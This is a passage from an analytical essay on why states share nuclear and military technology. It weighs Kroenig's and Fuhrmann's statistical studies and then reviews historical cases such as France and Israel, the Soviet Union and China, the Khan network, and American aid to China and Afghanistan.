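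Sharing an enemy raised the yearly chance of an agreement from 0.35 per cent to 0.42 per cent. At those rates, the model predicts about ten agreements a year if no pair of states shared an enemy and about twelve if every pair did. Fuhrmann calls this the most modest effect among his main explanations. A military alliance between the two states nearly doubled the chance, from 0.34 to 0.67 per cent, and armed conflict between them cut it by almost two-thirds.

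The effect of a shared enemy is also fragile. The coefficient fell by nearly three-quarters once Fuhrmann added controls such as wealth, distance and nuclear resources, and it was then significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. The effect was clear during the Cold War but not from 1992 to 2000. But it was stronger when he counted cooperation as lasting 15 years, the typical life of an agreement, rather than only in the year of signature.

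A related result is closer to the idea of weakening a leading power. In a given year, enemies of a superpower were about 50% more likely than other states to receive a civilian nuclear agreement. Before 1970 they were less likely to receive one, and the positive relationship was strongest after the Soviet Union collapsed. Fuhrmann takes this as evidence that states use civilian nuclear trade to constrain the strongest powers. During the Cold War, however, an enemy of one superpower was often a friend of the other, which could have supplied it because of that friendship. This explanation fits the years after the Soviet collapse less well.

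Fuhrmann then examined ten deals that his model had failed to predict. They include German cooperation with Brazil, Italian cooperation with Iraq and Chinese cooperation with Algeria, all cases on Kroenig's list that a common enemy doesn't easily explain either. Oil was an especially clear motive when Brazil, France and Italy dealt with Iraq. Fuhrmann therefore tested whether oil producers received more agreements in general and found no significant support for the idea, though oil can still explain the three deals with Iraq.

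Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear agreements. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounce the bomb, were less likely to receive them. These results are uncomfortable for governments that promote civilian nuclear trade. The published version of the work, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, kept the argument that suppliers help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and added that democracies help other democracies.

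### Few cases, and arguments about how to count them

Kroenig's estimates of the effect of nuclear assistance depend on three countries that received help and went on to build a bomb: China, Israel and Pakistan. The result held when he removed any one of them from the data, but assistance was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. Kroenig does not find this surprising, since only one such country would then be left, and he is right that no method could find a reliable pattern in one case. But with so few cases, a new document about two of these countries could overturn the finding.

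Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that statistical work on nuclear weapons rests on contested dates and crude measures. For example, Kroenig dates Pakistan's first weapon to 1990, while Fuhrmann dates it to 1987. Kroenig reports that his results barely changed when he tried other acquisition dates.

Kroenig's decision to code assistance as either present or absent is harder to defend. A state counts as a recipient from the first year it receives any qualifying help, and it remains one permanently. France's help to Taiwan with reprocessing therefore has the same weight as its help to Israel, which according to Kroenig included a reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design, training in France and seats at French nuclear tests. Recording the amount of help would be more informative but would require detailed records of secret deals.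 Kroenig thinks few transfers are missing from his list altogether, because secret ones generally come to light within a few years.

### Did the help matter, or did suppliers choose likely winners?

Countries that received nuclear assistance already differed from those that did not. About three-quarters of the observations with assistance came from states in a long-running rivalry, compared with about a quarter of those without, and the figures for industrial capacity were similar. Such states might have built nuclear weapons even without assistance. Matching, which compares observations with assistance to similar ones without it, removes much of this difference. After matching, 77 per cent of the observations with assistance and 74 per cent of those without came from states in such a rivalry.

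But Kroenig's variable records only whether a state had a rival, not how frightened its leaders were or how much they wanted a bomb. If he is right that suppliers favour states that share their enemies, they will tend to help countries with dangerous enemies, which have strong reasons to build a bomb even without help. That makes it harder to measure how much the help contributed.

His best reply is the sample of 18 states with weapons programmes, all of which wanted the bomb to some degree. Help is still associated with a higher risk in that sample, but the ratio falls by nearly half and the lower end of its range is barely above 1. The 18 states surely also differed in how determined they were to get the bomb.

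In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp examines centrifuge development in 20 countries and argues that even developing states can build centrifuges with modest resources and little outside help. Kroenig's evidence suggests otherwise. From 1981 to 1991, Iraq tried and failed to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, before settling on electromagnetic separation. The two claims are compatible if help mostly saves time and reduces failed attempts. But if a recipient can manage alone, a supplier's help changes less and so does less harm to the common enemy, just as it would if another supplier were ready to step in.

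### Is civilian help safer?

Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about whether helping states build reactors spreads nuclear weapons. When Kroenig added a variable for foreign help in building a research or power reactor, states that had received such help were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although the result was significant in only some of his models. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states give up weapons in return for civilian technology, may be working. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training scientists or supplying reactors makes the spread of weapons more likely.

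Kroenig and Fuhrmann may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kroenig asked only whether a country had ever had help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann used agreements covering many kinds of cooperation. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, supports a narrower version of Fuhrmann's claim. Brown and Kaplow found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received technical aid related to the fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work.

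Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help as a cover, and in Fuhrmann's data, states with weapons programmes received more of it. He reports that his result holds after allowing for this. If so, a supplier could help to arm a rival's rival without meaning to, and we could not infer its intent from the outcome alone.

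### Explaining the past and predicting the next case

A model can fit past cases well and still predict new ones poorly. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested how well the variables in this literature predict cases not used to fit the models, and found that most helped very little. Bell examined research on which states seek or acquire nuclear weapons, so his results count more directly against *Importing the Bomb* than against Kroenig's study of suppliers, though that study has the same shortage of events.

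Kroenig describes his theory of suppliers as probabilistic, and Wellerstein (2012) finds it hard to see what this means for real decisions. It should mean that, among many pairs of states, those with a common enemy trade nuclear technology more often, even if no single deal is certain. An insurer can use such odds because it has thousands of customers, but a government trying to work out whether Pakistan will sell centrifuges to Libya has only one case, and the chance of a sale in any given year will be low whether or not the two share an enemy.

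Wellerstein also objects that the model treats each state as a single decision-maker. National income can show whether a country needs money, but a sum too small to matter to a national budget may be very tempting to an official or an engineer. Kroenig's finding against economic motives is therefore weak evidence about what motivated the people who ran the Khan network. Open archives make it much easier to learn who made the decisions in France and Israel, and why. Wellerstein thinks historians may never find out whose reasons mattered in Pakistan.

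## What happened when states passed on nuclear technology?

Kroenig observes that much of the history of nuclear proliferation is a chain of one state helping the next. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. France's help to Israel was not part of this chain. Historians can read many Chinese and Soviet documents from the 1950s, but few internal Chinese government documents from the 1980s.

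### France and Israel

When David Ben-Gurion became Israel's prime minister again in 1955, he asked Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry, to work out how Israel could get the means to make nuclear explosives. The head of Israel's atomic energy commission wanted to develop the technology at home, but Peres saw no point in reinventing it and looked for a foreign supplier that would sell Israel nearly everything. In 1956, Cohen and Burr report, Israel asked the United States for help with a 10-megawatt reactor, but American officials wanted strict inspections because such a reactor can make plutonium, and Israel dropped the request.

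France became a willing supplier largely because of Egypt. Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and in September the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle that France would sell Israel a small research reactor. French political leaders approved the sale in October, at the end of the secret meeting at Sèvres where France, Britain and Israel planned their attack on Egypt. Over the following year the sale grew into the Dimona package.

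The French prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed a letter of approval on 1 October 1957, the day he lost office. According to the Center for Israel Education, he dated it 30 September so that nobody could question its validity. Some accounts say the main agreement was signed on 3 October, and others say 30 October. Sources also disagree about whether Israeli observers attended French nuclear tests. Kroenig says they did, but André Finkelstein, a French official at the time, said he didn't believe so, though he wasn't sure.

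Wellerstein thinks the French archives support Kroenig's explanation of the motive, which is that an Israeli bomb would complicate matters for Egypt, a country France saw as a threat because of its actions in Algeria. Finkelstein, who had worked on international affairs at France's Atomic Energy Commission, recalled more mixed motives in *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993). He described strong sympathy for Israel among French politicians, strong feeling against the Arab world because of the Algerian war, and a general drive to export. He said the Commission's head, Pierre Guillaumat, favoured the sale "just to make money", and Prime Minister Guy Mollet agreed to it but wanted a very high price. As part of the payment, Israel had to buy two dilapidated ships from France. One general argued, stupidly in Finkelstein's view, that half of America's physicists were Jewish and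 must be giving Israel their secrets, so France would get them too.

Finkelstein was speaking some 36 years later, had been only partly informed at the time and had never seen the contract. But the two accounts are compatible if ministers approved the deal to help Israel against Egypt while the Commission's managers wanted the income. In neither account was weakening the United States a motive. France hid the deal from Washington, but it would have had to do so whatever its motive.

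After returning to power in 1958, Charles de Gaulle ordered the help to stop because he wanted peace in Algeria, which meant appeasing Arab governments. The head of the French company in charge of the project told Finkelstein that it dismissed its staff as instructed, and that the Israelis started another company the same day and hired them all. Finkelstein thought that de Gaulle probably knew. The order took nearly two years to take effect, and Cohen believes that even then the government withdrew but let a private firm finish some of its contracts. Kroenig dates the end of the help to 1965. Official support faded along with France's quarrel with Nasser, which fits the common-enemy explanation, but deliveries continued after official support ended.

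France got little strategic return from helping Israel. Algeria became independent in 1962, five years before Israel had a weapon, so by then France was no longer fighting a war in which Nasser could interfere. France also faced few consequences. President Kennedy complained to the French foreign minister that Israel's programme gave the Russians "a pretext" to accuse the West, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In 1964 the American and British foreign ministers asked France not to share nuclear secrets, and French sources told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that France had not yielded. Israel never became France's enemy, though de Gaulle turned away from Israel and imposed an arms embargo at the time of the 1967 war.

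The United States was slow to respond, although it had good information. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, a 1960 intelligence report stated that Dimona was for weapons and would include a reprocessing plant. But later reports treated the plant's existence as an open question until the late 1960s. Eisenhower's officials considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. Kennedy pressed Israel hardest, Johnson began to overlook the program, and Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it stayed secret. The program hurt American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States lost little freedom to use force, since it had no plans to fight Israel.

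### The Soviet Union and China

Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1950 and offered China the protection of Soviet weapons, but Mao wanted his own. When Khrushchev visited in October 1954, Mao asked him for help. Khrushchev was taken aback and advised him to spend the money on China's economy, but offered a small research reactor. Three months later, Chinese leaders approved a secret weapons programme, and from then on they used Soviet civilian help to prepare for it. Soviet geologists searched for uranium in China, and Chinese physicists trained at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Soviet engineers built a reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, outside Beijing. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which tells this story, is based on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants.

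The Soviet Union first promised China explicitly military help in an agreement of 15 October 1957. The agreement covered a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, uranium hexafluoride (the compound that enrichment plants process), and missiles. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the Chinese nuclear programme range from 640, according to Russian sources, to more than 1,000, according to a former Chinese vice minister.

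Moscow restricted what these people could teach. Each weapons specialist could lecture only on his own part of a 1951 bomb design, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer one. The commander of the Soviet rocket forces told a missile instructor to discuss only equipment that had already reached China. China received the R-2 missile, an improved version of the German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's advanced weapons, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead of China.

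Historians dispute why Khrushchev agreed at all. Shen and Xia think he did so in return for Mao's political support. In June 1957 senior colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev. On 5 July he sent a member of the Soviet leadership to China to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told Nie that Moscow was willing to help with new weapons. Only weeks earlier the same adviser had said he would have to wait for instructions. The timing is suggestive, but Shen and Xia infer the motive from it and don't cite a record of Khrushchev giving this reason.

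The historian Victor Gobarev attributes the decision to Khrushchev's faith in world revolution and the importance he attached to China as an ally. Kroenig puts more weight on the United States and argues that Moscow lent China the key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants partly because it feared an American attack after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. That fear cannot explain an agreement signed ten months before the crisis began. But it might help explain why the aid continued, because the two governments signed a more detailed agreement on China's nuclear plants on 29 September 1958, during the crisis.

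In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai proposed that the Soviet Union pledged help because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this because a 1956 revision of the uranium agreement left China in charge of its own mines and ended Soviet investment in them. The historian Austin Jersild, using papers from the same Chinese file in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, describes the revision as the start of Chinese uranium exports to the Soviet Union. The payment terms for the help are also unclear. Kroenig treats the plant components as a loan, while Shen and Xia say the Soviet Union agreed to sell the enrichment equipment.

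The relationship soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen (Quemoy), an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union then felt obliged to promise China nuclear protection. During the fighting, an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to study it, but China stalled for months and then handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target. Khrushchev suspected that the Chinese had lost the part or were hiding it.

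Soviet officials began to stall in turn. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for the model bomb, objected to the storeroom's security, and approved it after China made improvements, but the model still did not arrive. According to one recollection, the model and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year because nobody would give the order to send them.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China that it would not send the model bomb for now. It said that the West might abandon talks on banning nuclear tests if it found out (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). It added that China would need at least two years to produce bomb material and had no use for the design until then. The test-ban talks were real, and Khrushchev had told China in the spring of 1958 that he wanted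 arms control agreements with the West. But in private he had a broader reason. His son Sergei recalled that after the crisis Khrushchev wanted any further nuclear help to depend on relations with China, and thought that if these did not improve, the later China mastered the technology, the better.

All Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by 23 August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. Nine of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build were complete, and China had to shut down another nine for lack of equipment and materials. China named its bomb project 596, after the month of the Soviet letter, and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia believe that China could not have tested a bomb by 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. Aleksei Brezhnev, then a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model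 a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without leverage.

*Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* ranks the Soviet refusal to supply a bomb among the most important causes of the split with China. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* adds Mao's Great Leap Forward, a disastrous attempt at rapid industrialisation, and China's border dispute with India. The Soviet Union had given China a nuclear industry but withheld the bomb, and it ended up with a hostile nuclear neighbour in place of its largest ally. It might have avoided some of this by refusing to help in 1957, or by keeping its promise in 1959.

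Soviet help strengthened China, which later sided with the United States, the leading power. A nuclear-armed China was at first an additional danger to the United States, but during the 1970s it became something closer to a partner. In 1979 Chinese officials were urging Americans to support Pakistan against the "Soviet peril", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2004).

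### China and Pakistan

China fought a war with India in 1962, and Pakistan fought one in 1965. When the United States stopped selling arms to both sides in the 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Two years later, shortly before Mao died, he and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, agreed on the outlines of a nuclear exchange.

By A. Q. Khan's account, China and Pakistan exchanged nuclear assistance. Khan, who had stolen centrifuge technology from a company in the Netherlands, went to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on what he had learned. Pakistanis later helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, and China sent Pakistan uranium hexafluoride in return, according to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

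China also supplied Pakistan with the bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. A Pakistani military transport plane collected the uranium from the western Chinese city of Ürümqi in 1982, according to Physics Today's (2009) summary of a *Washington Post* report, though *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* gives the year as 1981. According to Khan, the uranium was a loan, and Pakistan kept it in storage until 1985. When Pakistan offered to return it, the Chinese replied that Pakistan could keep it, in gratitude for the help with centrifuges. According to the Ploughshares Fund's *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said he knew of no other case in which a nuclear-armed state had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear one for military use.

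Most of these details come from Khan, who wrote them down after his disgrace and had reason to make himself look important. The Hindu reported his claim that the Chinese had made the gift "upon my personal request". Some independent evidence supports his story. The US State Department concluded in 1983 that China had helped Pakistan to produce bomb material and possibly to design a weapon. American and British intelligence officers later found Chinese-language papers among bomb designs that Pakistan had supplied to Libya.

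Kroenig states that China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology and that Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Khan says that Pakistan gave China enrichment expertise. Each country may have known things the other did not, and the State Department did report in 1983 that Pakistan had sought Chinese help with enrichment. The disagreement matters for how to classify the case because, if Khan is even partly right, China gave Pakistan the bomb design partly in exchange for expertise and not only as a gift to an ally.

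No known Chinese document explains the decision. The National Security Archive says the motive is a matter for speculation, but suggests that some in the Chinese military, which had a powerful voice in nuclear matters, may have thought it natural to help a partner against India. In 1982 American diplomats reported that China had entered the nuclear export business to earn foreign currency, and they suspected it of selling uranium or heavy water to Argentina and South Africa. Neither country shared an obvious enemy with China, and neither is known to have received a Chinese bomb design.

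A plan to weaken the United States would have made little sense when China handed over the uranium, because the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union and both were supporting Pakistan. China had, however, long condemned the superpowers' nuclear monopoly and treated the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal, and it did not join until 1992, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes.

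China faced almost no penalty for the transfer. In 1982 its diplomats refused to deny unequivocally to the Americans that it was helping Pakistan make a bomb. Three years later the United States and China formally agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power, which American companies wanted because contracts for Chinese reactors could be worth billions of dollars. Washington also kept waiving its sanctions on Pakistan, through which it was supplying rebels in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan.

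The benefit to Pakistan is harder to measure. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing an implosion bomb alone. Dennis found little sign that the Chinese material sped up the program, which fits Khan's claim that the uranium lay in storage for years. Pakistan had a weapon by about 1990 and has stayed on good terms with China. It tested in 1998, after India had tested earlier that year. In a letter to President Clinton, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, justified his country's tests partly by China's help to Pakistan. So the transfer constrained India but also gave it a reason to arm openly.

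### Pakistan and the Khan network

Khan had built a network of foreign manufacturers and middlemen to equip Pakistan's own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s the network also sold to other countries. Its agents met Iranian officials in Dubai in 1987 and offered them centrifuge drawings and parts. Libya became a customer in 1997 and ordered the most: thousands of centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and a bomb design. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges.

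The business collapsed in late 2003. Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya soon gave up its weapons programme and handed over what it had bought. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest for years. Khan later took back the confession. In 2008 he said that a North Korean plane had collected the centrifuges in 2000 and that the army had known all about it.

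Some evidence suggests Khan had official help. Soldiers guarded the laboratory the centrifuges came from, and it is hard to see how the machines could have reached an aircraft without anyone in the army noticing. Yet no public document shows a Pakistani government ordering any of the transfers. Khan ran his laboratory with very little supervision, and the network had much of Libya's equipment made in workshops outside Pakistan, which didn't require the army's cooperation. Wellerstein thinks very senior people were involved to some degree in allowing the transfers.

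Of Pakistan's nuclear customers, North Korea is the most likely to have made a deal with the state itself, because Pakistan's armed forces wanted its missiles. Pakistan's Ghauri missile, first tested in 1998, is a version of the North Korean Nodong, and many analysts believe that Pakistan traded centrifuges for it. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when the missile deal began, said that Pakistan had paid in cash. If Pakistan did trade centrifuges, it did so to get a missile that could reach Indian cities, and any harm to the United States was incidental.

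The Libyan case looks more like a business deal. Estimates put Libya's spending at about $100 million, much of which went to middlemen in several countries who had no stake in Pakistan's foreign policy.

Pakistan's dealings with Iran offer the best evidence of a strategy against the United States. General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief from 1988 to 1991, publicly favoured an alignment with Iran that would let both countries defy American pressure. Henry Rowen, then a senior Pentagon official, recalled Beg warning him in 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if American support ended. Beg has denied authorising any transfer. Even on Rowen's account, Beg was using the threat to preserve American aid, not to weaken the United States. The network had also approached Iran in 1987, before Beg commanded the army.

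All three customers were hostile to the United States, which fits Kroenig's explanation. Egypt, an American ally, may have met the network's representatives, but Kroenig finds that it received nothing sensitive. But Khan would have had the same customers if he only wanted money, because states on bad terms with Washington had few other places to buy centrifuges and would pay more for them. In 1990 a middleman also offered Khan's help to Iraq for cash, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and did not accept.

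Pakistan's government escaped serious punishment because the United States needed its help in the war in Afghanistan. In June 2004, four months after Khan's confession, the United States named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms. Pakistan suffered indirectly later, when the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India but refused Pakistan a similar deal. Khan's record weakened Pakistan's case.

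The transfers protected the recipients less than deterrence theory would suggest. Libya never got its enrichment plant working, and American and allied aircraft attacked its forces in 2011. North Korea did acquire a bomb, but the one it tested in 2006 used plutonium from its own reactor, so Pakistani centrifuges can't explain it, though they may have helped North Korea add a second source of bomb material. Iran built thousands of centrifuges based on Pakistani designs and still had no bomb when the United States and Israel attacked its enrichment plants in June 2025. Help that gets a country only partway to a bomb can invite the intervention that having one is supposed to prevent.

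### Aims and outcomes compared

The leading power in all four cases is the United States.

| Supplier and recipient | Common enemy | Was weakening the United States an aim? | What the recipient did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel | Egypt | No, a by-product | Built a bomb and stayed on its own course |
| Soviet Union, China | United States | Perhaps a secondary one | Built a bomb, broke with the supplier and armed Pakistan |
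| China, Pakistan | India | No, a by-product through later sales | Built a bomb and passed the design on |
| Pakistan, Iran | United States, arguably | Possibly, for some officials | Built enrichment plants |
| Pakistan, Libya | United States, arguably | Unproven, and money explains much of it | Gave up the programme and exposed the supplier |
| Pakistan, North Korea | United States, arguably | Unproven, and missiles explain much of it | Built a bomb, first by another route |

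The available documents do not show that weakening the United States was the main aim in any of these cases. A different explanation, that supplier and recipient shared an enemy, fits better because France and China each had a regional enemy in mind. An anti-American purpose is a serious possibility only for Pakistan, whose records are also the hardest to access. Newly released records could therefore change the conclusion about Pakistan more than the conclusions about the other suppliers.

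One of the six recipients, China, became an outright enemy of its supplier. Libya harmed its supplier in a different way, by telling the Americans and British where it had got its equipment.

Retransfer was more common. Pakistan sold Libya the weapon information it had received from China, and Physics Today reports that related information may have reached Iran. The design China gave Pakistan was one China had tested itself, not a copy of a Soviet design, though Soviet engineers had helped build the industry that produced it. North Korea later helped Syria build a reactor, using technology it had not received from Pakistan. Some researchers believe that Israel offered nuclear warheads to South Africa in 1975, which Israel denies. Excluding that allegation, three of the six recipients (China, Pakistan and North Korea) became suppliers, and only Pakistan clearly passed on what it had received.

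The suppliers faced little risk of punishment each time because American officials who discovered a transfer usually wanted something else from the states involved, whether good relations with Israel, reactor sales to China or access to Afghanistan through Pakistan. American officials sometimes pressed the recipients harder than the suppliers, as Kennedy did with Israel.

The time it took to build a bomb did more to spoil the suppliers' plans. Israel needed about ten years from the 1957 agreement to build a weapon, and China needed seven. By then France had left Algeria, and the Soviet Union and China were enemies. Among the suppliers, only China still shared an enemy with its recipient, Pakistan, when the recipient's bomb was ready.

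## Have states done the same with other military technology?

Conventional weapons such as missiles can be used soon after they arrive, so the supplier can hurt a rival before their quarrel ends, without the long delay that undermined the nuclear suppliers' plans. Superpowers also have less reason to hold back than with nuclear help, because a radar in a friendly country's fighter jet hardly limits their own freedom to intervene. The United States helped the Soviet Union's enemies in China and Afghanistan, and its officials recorded their reasons more openly than the nuclear suppliers did.

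### American technology for China

The United States began helping China in the early 1970s by sharing intelligence, when Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Chinese leaders what it knew about Soviet forces. The 1979 revolution in Iran then forced the United States to give up the listening posts there that it had used to track Soviet missile tests. China agreed to host replacements in its far west, and both governments received the data.

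In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Carter administration said it would sell China non-lethal military equipment (Congressional Research Service, 1981). It also wanted U.S. allies to relax controls on selling China civilian technology with military uses, while keeping those controls for the Soviet Union.

The Reagan administration opened government arms sales to China in 1984. The first deal, worth $98 million, modernised factories that made artillery ammunition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets*, the United States agreed in 1986 to supply 55 sets of avionics (radar, navigation and other flight electronics) for $550 million, so that the F-8, a Chinese interceptor based on older Soviet designs, could fly in all weathers. The aircraft's own radar could search only 25 miles ahead, according to The National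 Interest's *Why America Upgraded Chinese Fighter Jets With F-16 Parts*.

The Nautilus Institute's *1984 CINCPAC China assessment*, a US Pacific Command document, gives the official aims. One was to help China defend itself and "counter Soviet expansionist policies". Another was to make China prefer American equipment. The United States therefore wanted to constrain a rival and also to gain influence and sales.

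Some American analysts wanted to go further and sell China weapons, but others feared the consequences. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S., China and the Security of Taiwan* warned that a stronger China and a less secure Taiwan made war between them more likely, and that China was an unreliable partner because it was already mending relations with Moscow. The Pentagon also took the possibility of a hostile China seriously. Its *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* had to estimate how transfers would affect China's military balance with the United States as well as with the Soviet Union.

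China was a hesitant customer. The CIA's *Prospects for US Sales of Defense Related Equipment to China* (1981) predicted few purchases, because Chinese leaders were short of money and ranked the armed forces last among their modernisation goals. They also did not want to depend on another foreign supplier after the Soviet Union cut them off in 1960. The CIA's *China's New Westernized F-8 Fighter* expected them to press for the technology to make the avionics themselves, in addition to the 55 finished sets. Chinese leaders also worried that Washington would use the deal to justify new arms for Taiwan.

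The American programme to help China develop a modern jet fighter lasted almost a year after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, although The War Zone's *The U.S. Once Helped China Develop a Modern Jet Fighter* says that cooperation stopped abruptly after the crackdown. President Bush suspended military sales and deliveries but let work on long-term programmes continue, and China withdrew in May 1990, before production, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). An American arms embargo on China became law.

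China is now the rival that worries the Pentagon most. It had just over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and is on course for more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Pentagon assessment reported in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The American arms deals explain very little of this buildup, because the avionics for the F-8 fighter never entered service and the plane itself has long been obsolete. Civilian technology sold under the looser export rules is harder to trace and may have helped China more.

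The bargain looks tolerable today largely because the biggest sale fell through. If China's leaders had not sent in the army in 1989, the United States might have delivered the 55 sets and perhaps the means to make more. The listening posts were a better deal because they immediately gave the Americans something they badly wanted and left China with little it could later use against them.

### Stingers in Afghanistan

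The United States had armed the Afghan resistance for years before it sent the Stinger, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile. Its earlier aim was to keep the occupation expensive for Moscow. In 1985 President Reagan signed a directive to force the Soviets out, according to Small Wars Journal's *Did Reagan Defeat the Soviets in Afghanistan?*. Before the Stinger, the CIA had supplied only foreign-made weapons so that the American government could deny involvement. The Stinger was unmistakably American, so the government could no longer deny it credibly.

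Soviet forces used aircraft to bomb villages, lay mines, land troops and resupply isolated bases, partly because the Afghan army could not defeat the resistance on the ground. They relied on attack helicopters much as the Americans had in Vietnam (Kunkle 2023, *The Cobra and the Mongoose*). The resistance first fired Stinger missiles in September 1986, near Jalalabad, and brought down several helicopters. Soviet pilots responded by flying higher, dropping flares and flying more often at night, which made their attacks less accurate.

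People disagree about whether this changed the outcome of the war. According to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015), many former American Cold War hawks credit the Stinger with driving the Soviets out. The analyst Leonard Leshuk, in a passage reproduced by Rare Historical Photos, argues that air attacks on the resistance were declining before the missiles arrived and did not decline faster afterwards. He also argues that the missiles caused small losses by Soviet standards, and that Moscow had decided to leave before the resistance had them. In *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan*, Leshuk compares the missile's reputation with that of the Patriot, whose success in the 1991 Gulf War officials also exaggerated.

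The dates support Leshuk's view of the decision to leave. In November 1986, seven weeks after the first Stinger firing, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told his colleagues that the war should end within a year or two. That was too soon for the loss of a few dozen aircraft to have changed his mind, and he had been looking for a way out since 1985. But Soviet troops stayed until February 1989, and the missiles could have affected how they fought until then and how quickly they left. Leshuk's figures on air attacks don't settle this, because they don't distinguish attacks from a safer height from those at close range.

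The United States sent the last Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in 1988, as relations with Moscow improved and reports grew that fighters were selling them to Iran. According to Rare Historical Photos, a weak source for these figures, it started a $55 million programme in 1990 to buy back about 300 of them, or roughly $183,000 each. The journalist Steve Coll reports in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that about 600 of some 2,300 Stingers were still missing in 1996. A supplier that has to buy its weapons back competes with every other customer, and the owners learn from each offer how much the missiles are worth.

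### Russia, North Korea and China

Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. By then, North Korea had spent about nine months sending Russia shells for its war in Ukraine. Investigators have since learned a good deal about what North Korea supplied, but much less about what it received in return.

Russia is part of the reason, because in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement, whose first report is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). One member state estimated that North Korea shipped up to 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024, while independent researchers put the total at 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer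 period. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles that year, some of which British investigators identified from wreckage in Ukraine. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea acknowledged that North Korean troops had fought for Russia. South Korean military intelligence now counts more than 16,000 troops sent and at least 2,000 killed, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026).

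Outside investigators cannot inspect what Russia has sent to North Korea. The monitors say that Russia delivered at least one Pantsir vehicle (a mobile air-defence system), short-range air defences and jamming equipment. They also say that Russia shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, and that this data improved the missiles' guidance. Each claim relies on information from a single member state, which the monitors do not name. Ukrainian officials also saw the missiles become more accurate, which gives the claim about guidance some outside support.

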